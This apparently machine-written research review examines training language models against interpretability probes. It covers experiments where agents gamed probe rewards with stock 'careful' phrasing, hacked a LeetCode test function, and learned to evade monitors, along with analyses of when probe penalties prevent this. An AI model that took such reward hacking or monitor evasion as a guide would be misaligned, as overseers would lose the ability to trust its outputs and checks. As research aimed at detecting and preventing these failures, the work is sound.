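If the state is all the text so far, a frozen probe's score is an ordinary potential over histories, so the potential-based theorem applies as long as the potential is zero at the end. If the engineer instead adds the score itself to the reward, the earlier limits on safe weights apply.

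The frozen copy does not correct the probe's mistakes. An agent can still find texts that the probe scores too highly, and those scores stay too high for the whole run because the copy never changes. Prasad and colleagues included legibility and topic checks in their reward. They also chose simple probes, reasoning that a more flexible reward model can fit its limited training data in many ways, some of which fail on new text. In their hallucination experiments, the model learned the intended behaviour. They suggest that this was easier than evading the probe, but that more training might change this.

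Yeung and Ramaswamy use a copy that the program refreshes before each round of training, which gives less protection. The copy and the agent are identical when a round starts, so the first update is the same as a policy gradient update with a live probe. The copy then stays fixed for the rest of the round, but the next refresh brings in any change in the agent's activations. Over many rounds, the score for a given text can drift as it would with a live probe.

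This protection also limits the detector, because a frozen copy receives only the text. Two agents that write the same answer for different reasons therefore get the same score. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists questions that researchers might answer better from internals than from behaviour, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew it was in training. A frozen copy can be used to judge whether the text looks as if it came from a model with good reasons, but it has no access to the reasons of the agent that wrote it. The copy also stops learning once it is frozen, so if the agent later learns a fact that the copy lacks, the probe may treat a true statement as doubtful.

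### Is dropping the second term enough?

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on the output of interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", arguing that it teaches a model to defeat the tools that would reveal its misbehaviour. Researchers disagree about whether his argument applies when training never differentiates through the detector.

If a change to the weights rotates the residual stream but leaves every answer's probability unchanged, ∇ log π(y) has no component in that direction, so a policy gradient does not push the weights that way. Differentiating through the probe does push them that way if the rotation would raise the score. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that standard policy gradients put no direct pressure on activations to fool a probe. The proof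 covers methods that multiply log probabilities by a scalar reward, including those widely used for language models, but it does not cover every reinforcement learning algorithm.

Even when training does not differentiate through the probe, a model can learn to evade it through sampling. The text a model has already written helps determine its later activations, so a model that first describes a cheat as a sensible engineering choice may not trigger a deception probe when it goes on to cheat. If it happens to write such a passage and earns more reward, the policy gradient makes the passage more likely. The review notes that models have learned to fool monitors that read their written reasoning, although training against those monitors does not differentiate through them either.

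How much the missing gradient helps depends on how often the model already writes answers that the probe misses. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is wrong in a way that earns it 0.5 more reward than every other answer. Sampling 1,000 answers per update will produce one about every ten updates. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such answers by exp(0.5 / 0.05), or about 22,000, and writes them about 69 percent of the time. If the rate were one in a trillion, sampling would probably never find one unless partly successful versions also earned extra reward and led towards it, whereas differentiating through the probe would not require a sampled example.

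The rotation argument holds when the activations change and the policy does not. But training changes the policy, which also changes the activations, and some of those changes will happen to lower the probe's penalty. The reward cannot distinguish between two internal routes to the same text, but it can favour kinds of text whose activations have drifted in a direction that lowers the penalty.

Some commenters on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* expect reinforcement learning to do more damage than differentiating through a probe. One guesses that differentiation will mostly disable the probe it goes through, whereas reinforcement learning will find behaviour that evades many probes at once. Reward models, also raised in the discussion, are a partial counterexample. A reward model scores answers in much language model training and usually ends in a linear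 layer on the final activations, which makes it close to a probe, and developers have used reward models without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is normally a separate network from the agent, so this experience supports using a frozen copy more than using a live probe.

The post offers a more useful way to predict the outcome, based on whether the model can score well by behaving as intended. If it can, the detector only has to be harder to break than the intended behaviour is to learn. Otherwise, the detector has to withstand all the optimization pressure of training. On this view, a correctness probe is safer on puzzles the model can nearly solve than on puzzles far beyond its ability. But the engineer wants the probe for the hardest puzzles, where the model is least able to score well by finding correct solutions.

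*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared all three arrangements on a task where the model could cheat by "peeking". Models were trained with a live score without differentiation, a live score with it, or a score from a frozen copy, and every one of them peeked at a rate of at most 0.004. They solved the task honestly at rates of 0.48 to 0.60 with live scores and 0.71 with the frozen copy. Differentiation therefore did not bring the cheating back in this setting. However, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that ordinary reward penalties, with no gradient through the probe, were enough to make models shift their representations and evade it.

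### Keeping rewards away from what the detector reads

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the case against training ordinary language models on a detector's output but proposes a different design, modeled on human compassion. A person can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to what the person sees. Byrnes argues that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different parts, and uses prediction errors to update beliefs and rewards to update desires.

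An agent built this way would have separate belief weights and desire weights. The detector reads the belief weights' activations and its score feeds into the reward, but the reward updates only the desire weights. The score does not depend directly on the weights that the reward can change, so the second term of the gradient is zero even if the program differentiates through the detector. A reader of the post objected that the brain's detector might simply be robust, since an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful for many purposes. Byrnes replied that usefulness would preserve the accurate picture but not the detector's ability to read it. A mind could keep modelling a friend's feelings accurately in a form that the detector misses.

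On February 13, 2026, Byrnes added the qualification that an agent might already have two deceptive plans available, only one of which triggers the detector. Nothing in the design would create the undetected plan or improve its predictions, but if the agent tries it by chance, the reward will make the agent repeat it. A plan that partly evades the detector could also earn some extra reward and lead the agent gradually to one that evades it fully. The separation removes the second term of the gradient and leaves the first. The reward can also affect beliefs indirectly, because an agent's desires affect what it does and attends to, and therefore the experience from which it forms beliefs. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same training on an ordinary language model.

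Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested gradient routing, a technique that restricts which weights a given training signal can update. The commenter also noted that nobody knows whether a language model has weights responsible only for desires, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

Engineers can already make a cruder separation by freezing part of the agent. If the probe reads layer 20 of a 40-layer model, they can freeze every weight that feeds into layer 20 and train only the later layers. A given text then gets the same probe score throughout training, because its activations at layer 20 never change. The scores match those from a frozen copy of the whole model, without a second network to run. The agent can still find texts that the probe scores too highly, and it has to learn the task with only half its layers.

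## Experiments in which agents raised the score and lost the task

In their Countdown project, Yeung and Ramaswamy show how an agent can exploit even a very accurate probe. Because a program could check every equation, they could also see when the score stopped reflecting performance on the task.

### The probe as the only reward

The probe worked well as long as the model did not train on the probe's score. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted it to a model that had already trained on the checker's points. When they used it to pick the best of 16 attempts at each of 406 puzzles outside the model's training set, accuracy rose from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

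They then made the probe's score the entire reward for 100 training steps. The checker still graded the answers, but its grades were only logged. The first run started from the model on which they had fitted the probe. The second started from an earlier version, trained on worked examples but not yet with reinforcement learning.

| Step | First run: probe | First run: checker | Second run: probe | Second run: checker |
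|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Little went wrong in the first run for about 30 steps, but then the probe's score rose quickly and the checker's score collapsed. The second run failed from the start. Probes transferred between the two models with an AUROC of at least 0.95, so a poor match between the probe and the earlier model is not an obvious explanation. The earlier model solved far fewer puzzles, so it had less chance of getting a high score by solving them. That fits the view that a detector is safer on tasks the model can nearly solve, but one run from each starting point is not enough to establish it.

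Yeung and Ramaswamy call the checker's figure accuracy, but it is probably the average number of points, which includes 0.1 for each readable wrong equation. The figure was 0.17 at the end of the second run. A separate test found 7.7 percent of answers right, which would earn an average of 0.077 + 0.923 × 0.1 = 0.169 points if every wrong equation were readable. The losses are just as serious when measured as accuracy. The share of puzzles the model solved with its first equation fell from 55.0 to 23.6 percent in the first run and from 29.0 to 7.3 percent in the second.

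Both runs included a KL penalty, but its strength was only 0.001, so it could hardly hold the model back. At that strength, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the exponential rule multiplies its odds relative to the other by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits.

The program refreshed the probe's copy of the model before each round, so some of the rise in the score may have come from changed activations. Measuring how much would require scoring the final answers with the original model as well.

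### Reasoning that looked careful

In a language model of this kind, the activations at one point depend only on the text up to that point. The probe read them just before the equation, so the equation could not affect the score. The score therefore rewarded the model for writing the sort of reasoning that usually comes before a right answer, whether or not the equation was right.

To measure part of what changed, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of stock phrase appeared in each piece of reasoning, including "let me", "therefore", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. They did this for 8,000 answers from the model trained on the checker and 8,000 from the end of the second probe run.

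| | Trained on the checker | After the second probe run |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of kinds (out of 7) | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Answers with at least three kinds | 15% | 100% |
| Correlation between the count and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Right answers | 60.7% | 7.7% |

In one puzzle, the model had to make 25 from the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68. It began its response with "Let me analyze this step by step" and gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) as its answer, which equals 84.

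The probe was trained on answers in which careful style and correct arithmetic tended to occur together, so its training did not require it to distinguish them. Once the reward depended on the probe alone, the model could earn it by writing in a careful style even when the arithmetic was wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the measurements support only part of it. A count that correlates with correctness at 0.32 would, by itself, give an AUROC of roughly 0.7, so the probe must have used other information to reach 0.98. The correlation would also tend to fall once every answer contained several stock phrases and few answers were right. One could test the explanation directly by inserting the phrases into old wrong answers and checking whether the scores rise. As a remedy, Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting the probe to right and wrong solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose,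 but they did not try it.

The phrase counts also do not explain the first run. Yeung and Ramaswamy say that the model in that run learned to ramble, writing several equations one after another. But according to their appendix, the training program in related experiments cut off every answer after its first equation, and they traced the extra equations to a mismatch in how the evaluation handled the end of a text. If the probe runs used the same cut-off, the model received no reward for rambling.

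The same confusion between form and quality occurs in a larger model. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. Some of its features separated the two groups clearly. But a classifier that used only the solution's length, whether the reasoning had ended and whether there was a boxed final answer reached an AUROC of 0.70, though this varied a lot between test splits. Among the high-reward solutions, 99 percent had a boxed answer, compared with 69 percent of the low-reward ones. Rewarding those features might therefore produce solutions that look more complete instead of better reasoning. Nagilla and colleagues did no reinforcement learning with the features, so they did not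 show that an agent would exploit this weakness.

A detector that reads only text can have this weakness too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a large language model acted as the judge, setting the reward by comparing each answer with a reference solution. The model being trained eventually wrote answers of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), often just an opening such as "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them.

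### Steering along the probe's direction

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the model used the direction that the probe reads. They took about 100 unfinished answers, pushed the activations at the end of the reasoning along that direction, and let the model continue. For comparison, they pushed the activations by the same amount in a random direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A push of size 1 is as long as the average activation vector.

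| Size of push | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 25.3 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 22.7 |

In the model trained on the checker, the probe's direction predicted correctness very well, but pushing along it had no more effect than a random push. At the end of the first probe run, a push of size 1 along the probe's direction gave 8.3 points more accuracy than a random one. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had given the direction some control over the model's answers.

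The evidence for this is weak. The push along the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, or one or two answers. Most of the gap comes from a fall in accuracy after the random push, and at size 2 the gap reverses. With so few answers, such a gap has a standard error of about 6 points.

A control experiment weakens the case further, although Yeung and Ramaswamy present it as support. They pushed the same trained model along a second direction, which was related to correctness but was not used in the reward. As they expected, this did no better than a random push. But the random push of size 1 gave 25.8 percent in this experiment, against 17.0 percent in the earlier one, and the probe's direction has no advantage over the higher figure.

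### Keeping the checker in the reward

Two variants kept the checker and did not collapse. Both started from the earlier model and ran for 100 steps, as did the ordinary training on the checker. The first multiplied the probe's score by the checker's points. The second had the model write eight attempts at each puzzle and updated it using only the four with the highest probe scores, with rewards set by the checker alone.

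| Training | First equation right | Equations per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Probe × checker | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Best four of eight by probe score | 59.8% | 0.91 |

These percentages come from 16 attempts at each of 500 puzzles, and attempts at the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 8,000 attempts as independent would give p < 0.001 for the 2.8-point gain from multiplying, but when Yeung and Ramaswamy used one attempt per puzzle, the p-value was about 0.18. The 1.5-point gain from selection was not significant on that test either. The results therefore show that these two runs avoided the collapse, but they don't establish that the probe improved accuracy.

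Selection most clearly affected the number of equations. After selection, attempts averaged 0.91 equations, so at least 9 percent contained none, although Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the new style as committing early and getting it right. Selection changed the model's behaviour even though the probe's score never entered the reward, as expected when a program filters attempts without reweighting them.

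Yeung and Ramaswamy rank another design as safer than either of these. It uses the probe's scores for the other attempts as the baseline in the policy gradient, which should give the model no incentive to fool the probe. They wrote the code but did not run the comparison, so its performance is unknown.

They conclude that a probe is safer the less "gradient access" the policy has to it. The term refers to how much the probe's score steers the policy gradient, and none of their runs differentiated through the probe. A simpler explanation that also fits these runs is that including the checker in the reward prevents collapse, since the checker was part of the reward in both stable runs and in neither of the two that collapsed. An experiment that kept the checker and gradually increased the probe's influence could distinguish the two explanations.

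That would also test the engineer's original proposal to add the probe's score to the checker's points, which Yeung and Ramaswamy did not try. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes an additive reward that failed. The agent collected rewards for desirable-looking behaviour without getting more answers right, and by step 1,302 the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The guide recommends giving these rewards only when the answer is correct, which is close to multiplying them by the checker's points. It also argues that adjusting the weights only moves the problem elsewhere, but this is too strong as a general claim because a small enough weight on a bounded score limits the possible loss.

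All the reward experiments in the Countdown project used one small model, one type of puzzle and one training algorithm. Yeung and Ramaswamy found an equally accurate probe in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did not train that model on the probe's score.

### Robots that chose the wrong action

Sparse autoencoder features might make a better reward than a probe because they are easier to interpret. The 2026 workshop paper *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested this idea in a simulator on Octo, a general-purpose robot policy. Some features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The experiment involved no training. At each point, a program generated several candidate action sequences and executed the one with the highest feature score.

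The program found sequences with much higher scores than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed the task in only one of four episodes. Choosing at random, or by the score of a random feature, also gave one success in four. The same sampling program without reranking succeeded three times, and the original policy succeeded all four times.

Four episodes are too few to show much. If reranking made no difference, a gap at least as large as one success against three would still arise about a quarter of the time. The original policy succeeded in every episode, so no reward could have improved its success rate. Random reranking did equally badly, so the harm may have come from switching between candidate sequences, regardless of what the features measured. The experiment shows that a program can raise the feature score without visible benefit, but it does not show what would happen if a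 robot were trained on that score.

A much larger study of robots, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found a less obvious failure. The researchers trained a robot in simulation to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from camera images and an instruction, not from the robot's activations. After training, the robot opened the correct drawer more often, but also opened the wrong one more often.

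| Outcome in simulation | Before training | Change with Robometer | Change with true success as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Wrong drawer, task failed | 14.1% | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

These are averages over five training runs per reward, each tested on 512 episodes. With three more runs per reward, the difference in wrong-drawer failures remained clear (p = 0.0002). It also appeared on a physical robot, where these failures occurred in 24.2 percent of 120 trials after training with Robometer and 10.0 percent after training with the true reward.

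Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.85, but it was only 0.54 for distinguishing between opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one. The overall score was much higher because about five in six of the robot's early failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress, and Robometer could recognise those easily.

The exponential rule explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Training shifts probability towards attempts that score higher than those they can replace, so wrong-drawer failures could replace low-scoring failures, as successes did, without having to score higher than successes.

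Luo and colleagues used this rule to correctly predict the direction of the effect in nine out of nine studies, making seven of the predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and the rule flagged one of three arrangements. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The training studies cover only two simulated tasks, and the rule requires someone to think of the wrong outcome and label it first.

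### A sycophancy penalty that moved the probe

The probe was the only reward in the Countdown runs that collapsed. Another student project from the same Stanford course used a probe as one of several reward terms to study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users when they are wrong. The student trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which the user stated a belief in the wrong answer, then tested it on 200 others.

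The detector was a single direction in the model's activations, pointing from responses written under instructions to be honest towards those written under instructions to please the user. Unlike the direction in the Countdown model, this one clearly influenced behaviour before training. Pushing the activations along it raised a judge's sycophancy rating from 4 to 90 out of 100 on a small set of test questions.

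The reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted two penalties. The first was a second language model's rating of how far the response deferred to the user, divided by 100. The second was the score along the sycophancy direction, computed with a frozen copy of the original model and measured in standard deviations from that model's average.

After training, the probe's score on the frozen copy fell by 2.01 units, or about 0.9 standard deviations, which added 0.9 points to the reward. The judge's rating fell by 1.69 out of 100, which added 0.017 points, and accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which added 0.005. Almost all the improvement in reward came from the probe. The probe's scale made this likely, because lowering its score by one standard deviation added as much reward as lowering the judge's rating from 100 to 0.

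The student also scored the final responses with the trained model's own activations. This score had fallen further, by 2.76 units. About 73 percent of the fall came from changes in the text, which also lowered the score from the frozen copy. The rest came from changes in how the trained model processed the same text. The reward never depended on this second part, because the probe read only the frozen copy, so it is more likely a side effect than something the model learned in order to fool the probe.

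This was a single run with one set of weights. The change in the judge's rating was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of about 5.5 points to a rise of about 2. Two runs without the probe penalty lowered the rating by 4.4 and 7.5 points, and the smaller drop is within that range. So the project shows that the probe's score can change a lot while judged behaviour barely changes. It does not show that adding the probe made the judge's penalty less effective, or which detector measured sycophancy better.

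### Warning signs the failures share

A score that rises much faster than the agent's skill plausibly could is a reason to stop and check. In the second Countdown run, the probe's score rose from 0.47 to 0.86 in 20 steps. When the same model was trained on the checker, its accuracy took 100 steps to rise by about 25 percentage points. If the probe's final score of 0.99 had been accurate, a model with only half a billion parameters would have been solving nearly every puzzle.

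Another sign is that outputs become alike in ways the task does not require, as when every Countdown answer came to include the same stock phrases. A designer can watch for this without a checker by tracking length, openings and formatting. If some answers have been checked, the designer can also see whether the features that used to predict success still do.

The checked sample can be small, as long as it is large enough to detect the change in question. Accuracy measured on 128 answers has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 5-point fall by step 30 of the first Countdown run could be chance, but the 19-point fall by step 60 is too large for that. The designer should also count different kinds of failure separately, because the drawer robot's success rate rose while it was learning to open the wrong drawer.

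When a reward has several terms, logging each one in units of reward shows which ones the agent is improving. In the sycophancy run, such a log would have shown the probe contributing about 40 times as much as judged behaviour and accuracy combined.

A detector's accuracy before training did little to predict the failure in any of these cases. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compared real and simulated detectors in coding experiments with ten runs per condition. The simulated detectors made random errors and were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time, yet they suppressed cheating at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. An agent can learn to exploit a real detector's errors because they tend to recur on the same kind of text, but it can't learn to exploit random ones.

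## Experiments in which a detector reward produced the intended behaviour

Some agents trained on a detector's score have learned what their designers wanted, even though the detectors made mistakes. The most fully documented case is the hallucination study by Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They rewarded a language model for correcting its own false claims, and it made fewer of them after training.

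### How the hallucination study worked

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Prasad and colleagues used Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. They kept 999 of the questions for testing. The method has four steps:

1. As the model writes an answer, one probe picks out each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
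2. Another probe reads the activations across that stretch and estimates how likely the claim is to be false.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the program opens a separate conversation and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The model chooses and writes a short passage to match.
4. One probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. Each estimates the probability that the passage deals with the false claim properly.

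Only the last step supplies the reward, which is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score.

The original Gemma model judges legibility and relevance by reading the passage, because the probes were not trained to detect gibberish or a change of subject. The three terms are multiplied, so a high probe score cannot make up for illegibility. The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model.

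A good correction is harder to produce than a good retraction because it must supply a true replacement as well as identify the doubtful claim and admit uncertainty. A model trained on this reward alone might therefore retract everything. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions and let the program adjust the weight on this target during the 360 training steps, much like the multiplier λ in a constraint.

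### Where the 58 percent reduction comes from

On the test questions, the complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. The system includes the trained model and the probes that monitor it as it writes. For each flagged claim, the model attempts 32 repairs. The program decides whether to retract or correct the claim by majority vote among the attempts, then keeps the attempt with the highest reward score.

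| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model's own writing, with no repairs | 10 |
| The effect on later text of placing repairs in the answer | 35 |
| Errors that the repairs themselves resolve, on balance | 13 |

Without the probes, the trained model would gain only the first 10 points. Even these are a side effect, because the reward depended on the repairs, not on the original answers.

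The 35 points arise because each repair becomes part of the text from which the model continues. A corrected date, for example, may stop it from building more claims on the wrong one. Much of this effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues report that the original Gemma model achieved a 24.9-point reduction by using the same probes and placing its own repairs in the text. Its overall reduction was about 31 percent, so roughly half of the headline figure did not require training on the reward. Making 32 attempts instead of one contributed only a little.

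The last 13 points of the reduction are fewer than expected from the repair rates. The probes flagged 56 percent of the false claims the trained model made. The model corrected 22 percent of those, retracted 36 percent and mishandled the rest, so it resolved about a third of all its false claims. Before these repairs, 55 percent of the original hallucinations remained, so resolving a third of them should have removed about 18 points. Some repairs probably made the text worse, since about 15 percent of the flagged claims were true and a correction can introduce a new error.

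### Checking for cheaper explanations

A model could reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims. Without repairs in the text, the trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so this small difference does not explain the 10-point improvement. With repairs in the text, the average fell to 59.1. If the missing claims were mostly doubtful ones, some of the 35-point effect comes from greater caution, which a designer may also want, rather than from better recall.

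The trained model scored about the same as the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The largest change was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. These tests may miss some losses. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Prasad and colleagues measured 23.3 for the original model, far below the 83.8 its developers had reported, so their test was a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

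Gemini 2.5 Pro also compared 1,000 pairs of answers, one from each model, with the models' identities hidden. It chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time. The training had not visibly made ordinary answers worse, although a grader that weighed accuracy heavily might have been expected to choose the model with fewer errors more often.

Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's. The probes selected successful repairs just as well, so a deployed system needs only one copy of the model. This test used a single training run.

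### A reward with no original optimum

Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same repairs with web search would have cost about $344,000. Because of that cost, they replaced the task reward with the probe rewards instead of combining the two. Since training used no task reward, there were no original optimal policies for the probes to preserve.

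One could still treat Gemini's grade as the task reward that the designer would have used. If the probe's score never differed from that grade by more than ε, the policy with the best probe score would have an average grade at most 2ε below the best possible, because the probe may overrate that policy by up to ε and underrate the policy with the best grade by up to ε. But ε must cover the largest error, so a single bad correction that scores 0.95 when its grade is 0 raises ε to at least 0.95 and makes the limit useless.

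The evidence of success therefore depends on outside grading of the results, and the grader was not fully independent. Gemini with web search supplied the training labels for the probes and also counted the hallucinations at the end. If Gemini tends to label a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes will have learned the same error, and the final count will miss those claims. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. A different grader, or human fact-checkers who had not seen Gemini's labels, would provide a stronger test.

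Choosing the best of 256 repairs by probe score also worked nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. The activations evidently contained information about the quality of a repair that the model did not use when prompted for a rating.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire agreed that techniques like this are immature and probably should not be used on frontier models yet.

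### Probes that mark answers against a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for marking an open-ended answer. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to mark answers against rubrics. A small, frozen language model, separate from the agent, processes the question, the answer and one criterion. A linear probe then uses the model's activations at the last token to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. For example, weights of 3 and 1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a reward of (2.7 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.8.

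OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied 3,766 verdicts on 500 answers as training labels, for about $2.43. Xie and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on science questions, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o graded the results. The table also shows how closely each type of judge matched GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, measured by macro-F1. This score gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

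| Judge that set the reward | Agreement on fixed answers | Agent's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Every probe improved the agent, but the probe that was most accurate on fixed answers improved it least. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored too many of the agent's answers near the maximum. If four answers of different quality all score between 0.98 and 0.99, a small error can reverse their order, and the training method has little other information to use.

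GPT-4o both labelled and graded here, as Gemini did in the hallucination study, but Xie and colleagues also ran two checks that did not depend on GPT-4o. In a blind comparison, members of the research team, who had an interest in the result, preferred the trained agent's answer to the original agent's in 72 of 100 cases. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with known answers, accuracy rose from 33.5 to 38.8 percent. That is only about ten more correct answers, but an agent that had only learned to score well with the rubric judge would not be expected to improve on this test.

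Judging with the probe was also faster, taking 2.3 hours of computation compared with 25 for the written verdicts. Because judging ran in parallel with other work, this shortened the whole training run by only about a fifth, from 11.2 hours to 8.9.

### Penalizing a coding agent for cheating

The hallucination and rubric probes replaced a task reward. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) instead used a probe to penalize a particular way of exploiting a task reward. The agent, Qwen3-4B, wrote programs to solve LeetCode problems, and a function named run_tests() checked each solution. A loophole let the agent define its own version of that function and earn full reward for a wrong solution, which is an example of reward hacking.

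Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09 percent of answers. After training with no intervention, it hacked 79 percent of the test problems. In another 14 percent it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway.

Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacked and honest answers to problems they had set aside. When the probe flagged an answer, they subtracted the reward for a correct solution from that answer's reward, without differentiating through the probe. The model did not learn to hack in any of the three runs, and the final models hacked 0 percent of the test problems. Each run produced at most three hacked answers out of about 51,000.

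Using the probe to discard flagged answers worked less well than using it to penalize them, and one run in three learned to hack. Discarding a hack gives the agent no reason to avoid it, and related habits can persist. Even with a perfect detector, when the program discarded every successful hack, the final hacking rate rose to 0.9 percent because the agent kept earning reward for correct answers that also replaced the function.

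Three runs are too few to show that the penalty is reliable. A method that fails a third of the time would still succeed in all three runs about 30 percent of the time. The follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten runs per setting and trained for twice as many steps. In most runs with a simple probe penalty, the model learned to hack.

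The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference. The follow-up's standard probe learned from examples in other settings. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from the same coding environment, it suppressed hacking, as the 2025 probe had. A designer can build such a probe only after seeing the hack, for example by first letting a model train without protection.

### When does honest work pay better?

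The follow-up pays 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3 points. Take a detector that gives the wrong verdict at random on a share e of answers. A hack passes the tests but is flagged with probability 1 − e, so on average it earns

3.5 − 3 × (1 − e) = 0.5 + 3e.

An honest attempt that succeeds with probability q earns

0.5 + 3q − 3e,

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honest work pays better when q > 2e, that is, when the agent's success rate is more than twice the detector's error rate.

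With e = 0.1 and q = 0.35, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25, matching the figures in the follow-up. On the study's hardest set of problems, where the agent initially solved 20 percent, the detector's error rate must be below 10 percent. On the easiest set, where the agent initially solved 49 percent, the error rate could be as high as about 24 percent. The calculation is too optimistic, though, because a real detector's errors are not random.

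Easier problems also made hacking less common in runs without a detector. All ten of those runs on the hard set learned to hack, compared with 60 percent on the easy set. Hacking still earned more reward than honest work on the easy set, but an agent that often succeeds honestly has less to gain when it first finds a hack.

A penalty of half the reward for a correct solution did not stop the reward hacking. When the penalty was twice that reward and proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed into writing almost only wrong answers. No setting removed reward hacking entirely without some loss of performance.

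### Medical questions and biographies

The follow-up also tested whether better design would help on two tasks without a clear-cut hack. In one, a medical chat, the reward gave 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. Models learned to agree with patients too often, and a simple probe penalty made no difference.

The researchers then made the probe flag more answers, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them. Together, these changes reduced agreement with wrong guesses by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward, while performance fell by only 1.2 points. Discarding worked better than penalizing here, the reverse of the 2025 result, so the better choice appears to depend on the probe and the task.

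In the other task, the agent wrote short biographies and was rewarded for accuracy, quality and the number of facts. Adding invented facts increased the reward. The same kind of changes to the probe reduced this behaviour by only 9 points, whereas an improved language-model judge, which read the biographies themselves, suppressed it fully. The probe had detected 68 percent of the invented facts in its training data but only about 30 percent of the bad answers that emerged as the agent learned to invent facts.

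### When a simple check does as well

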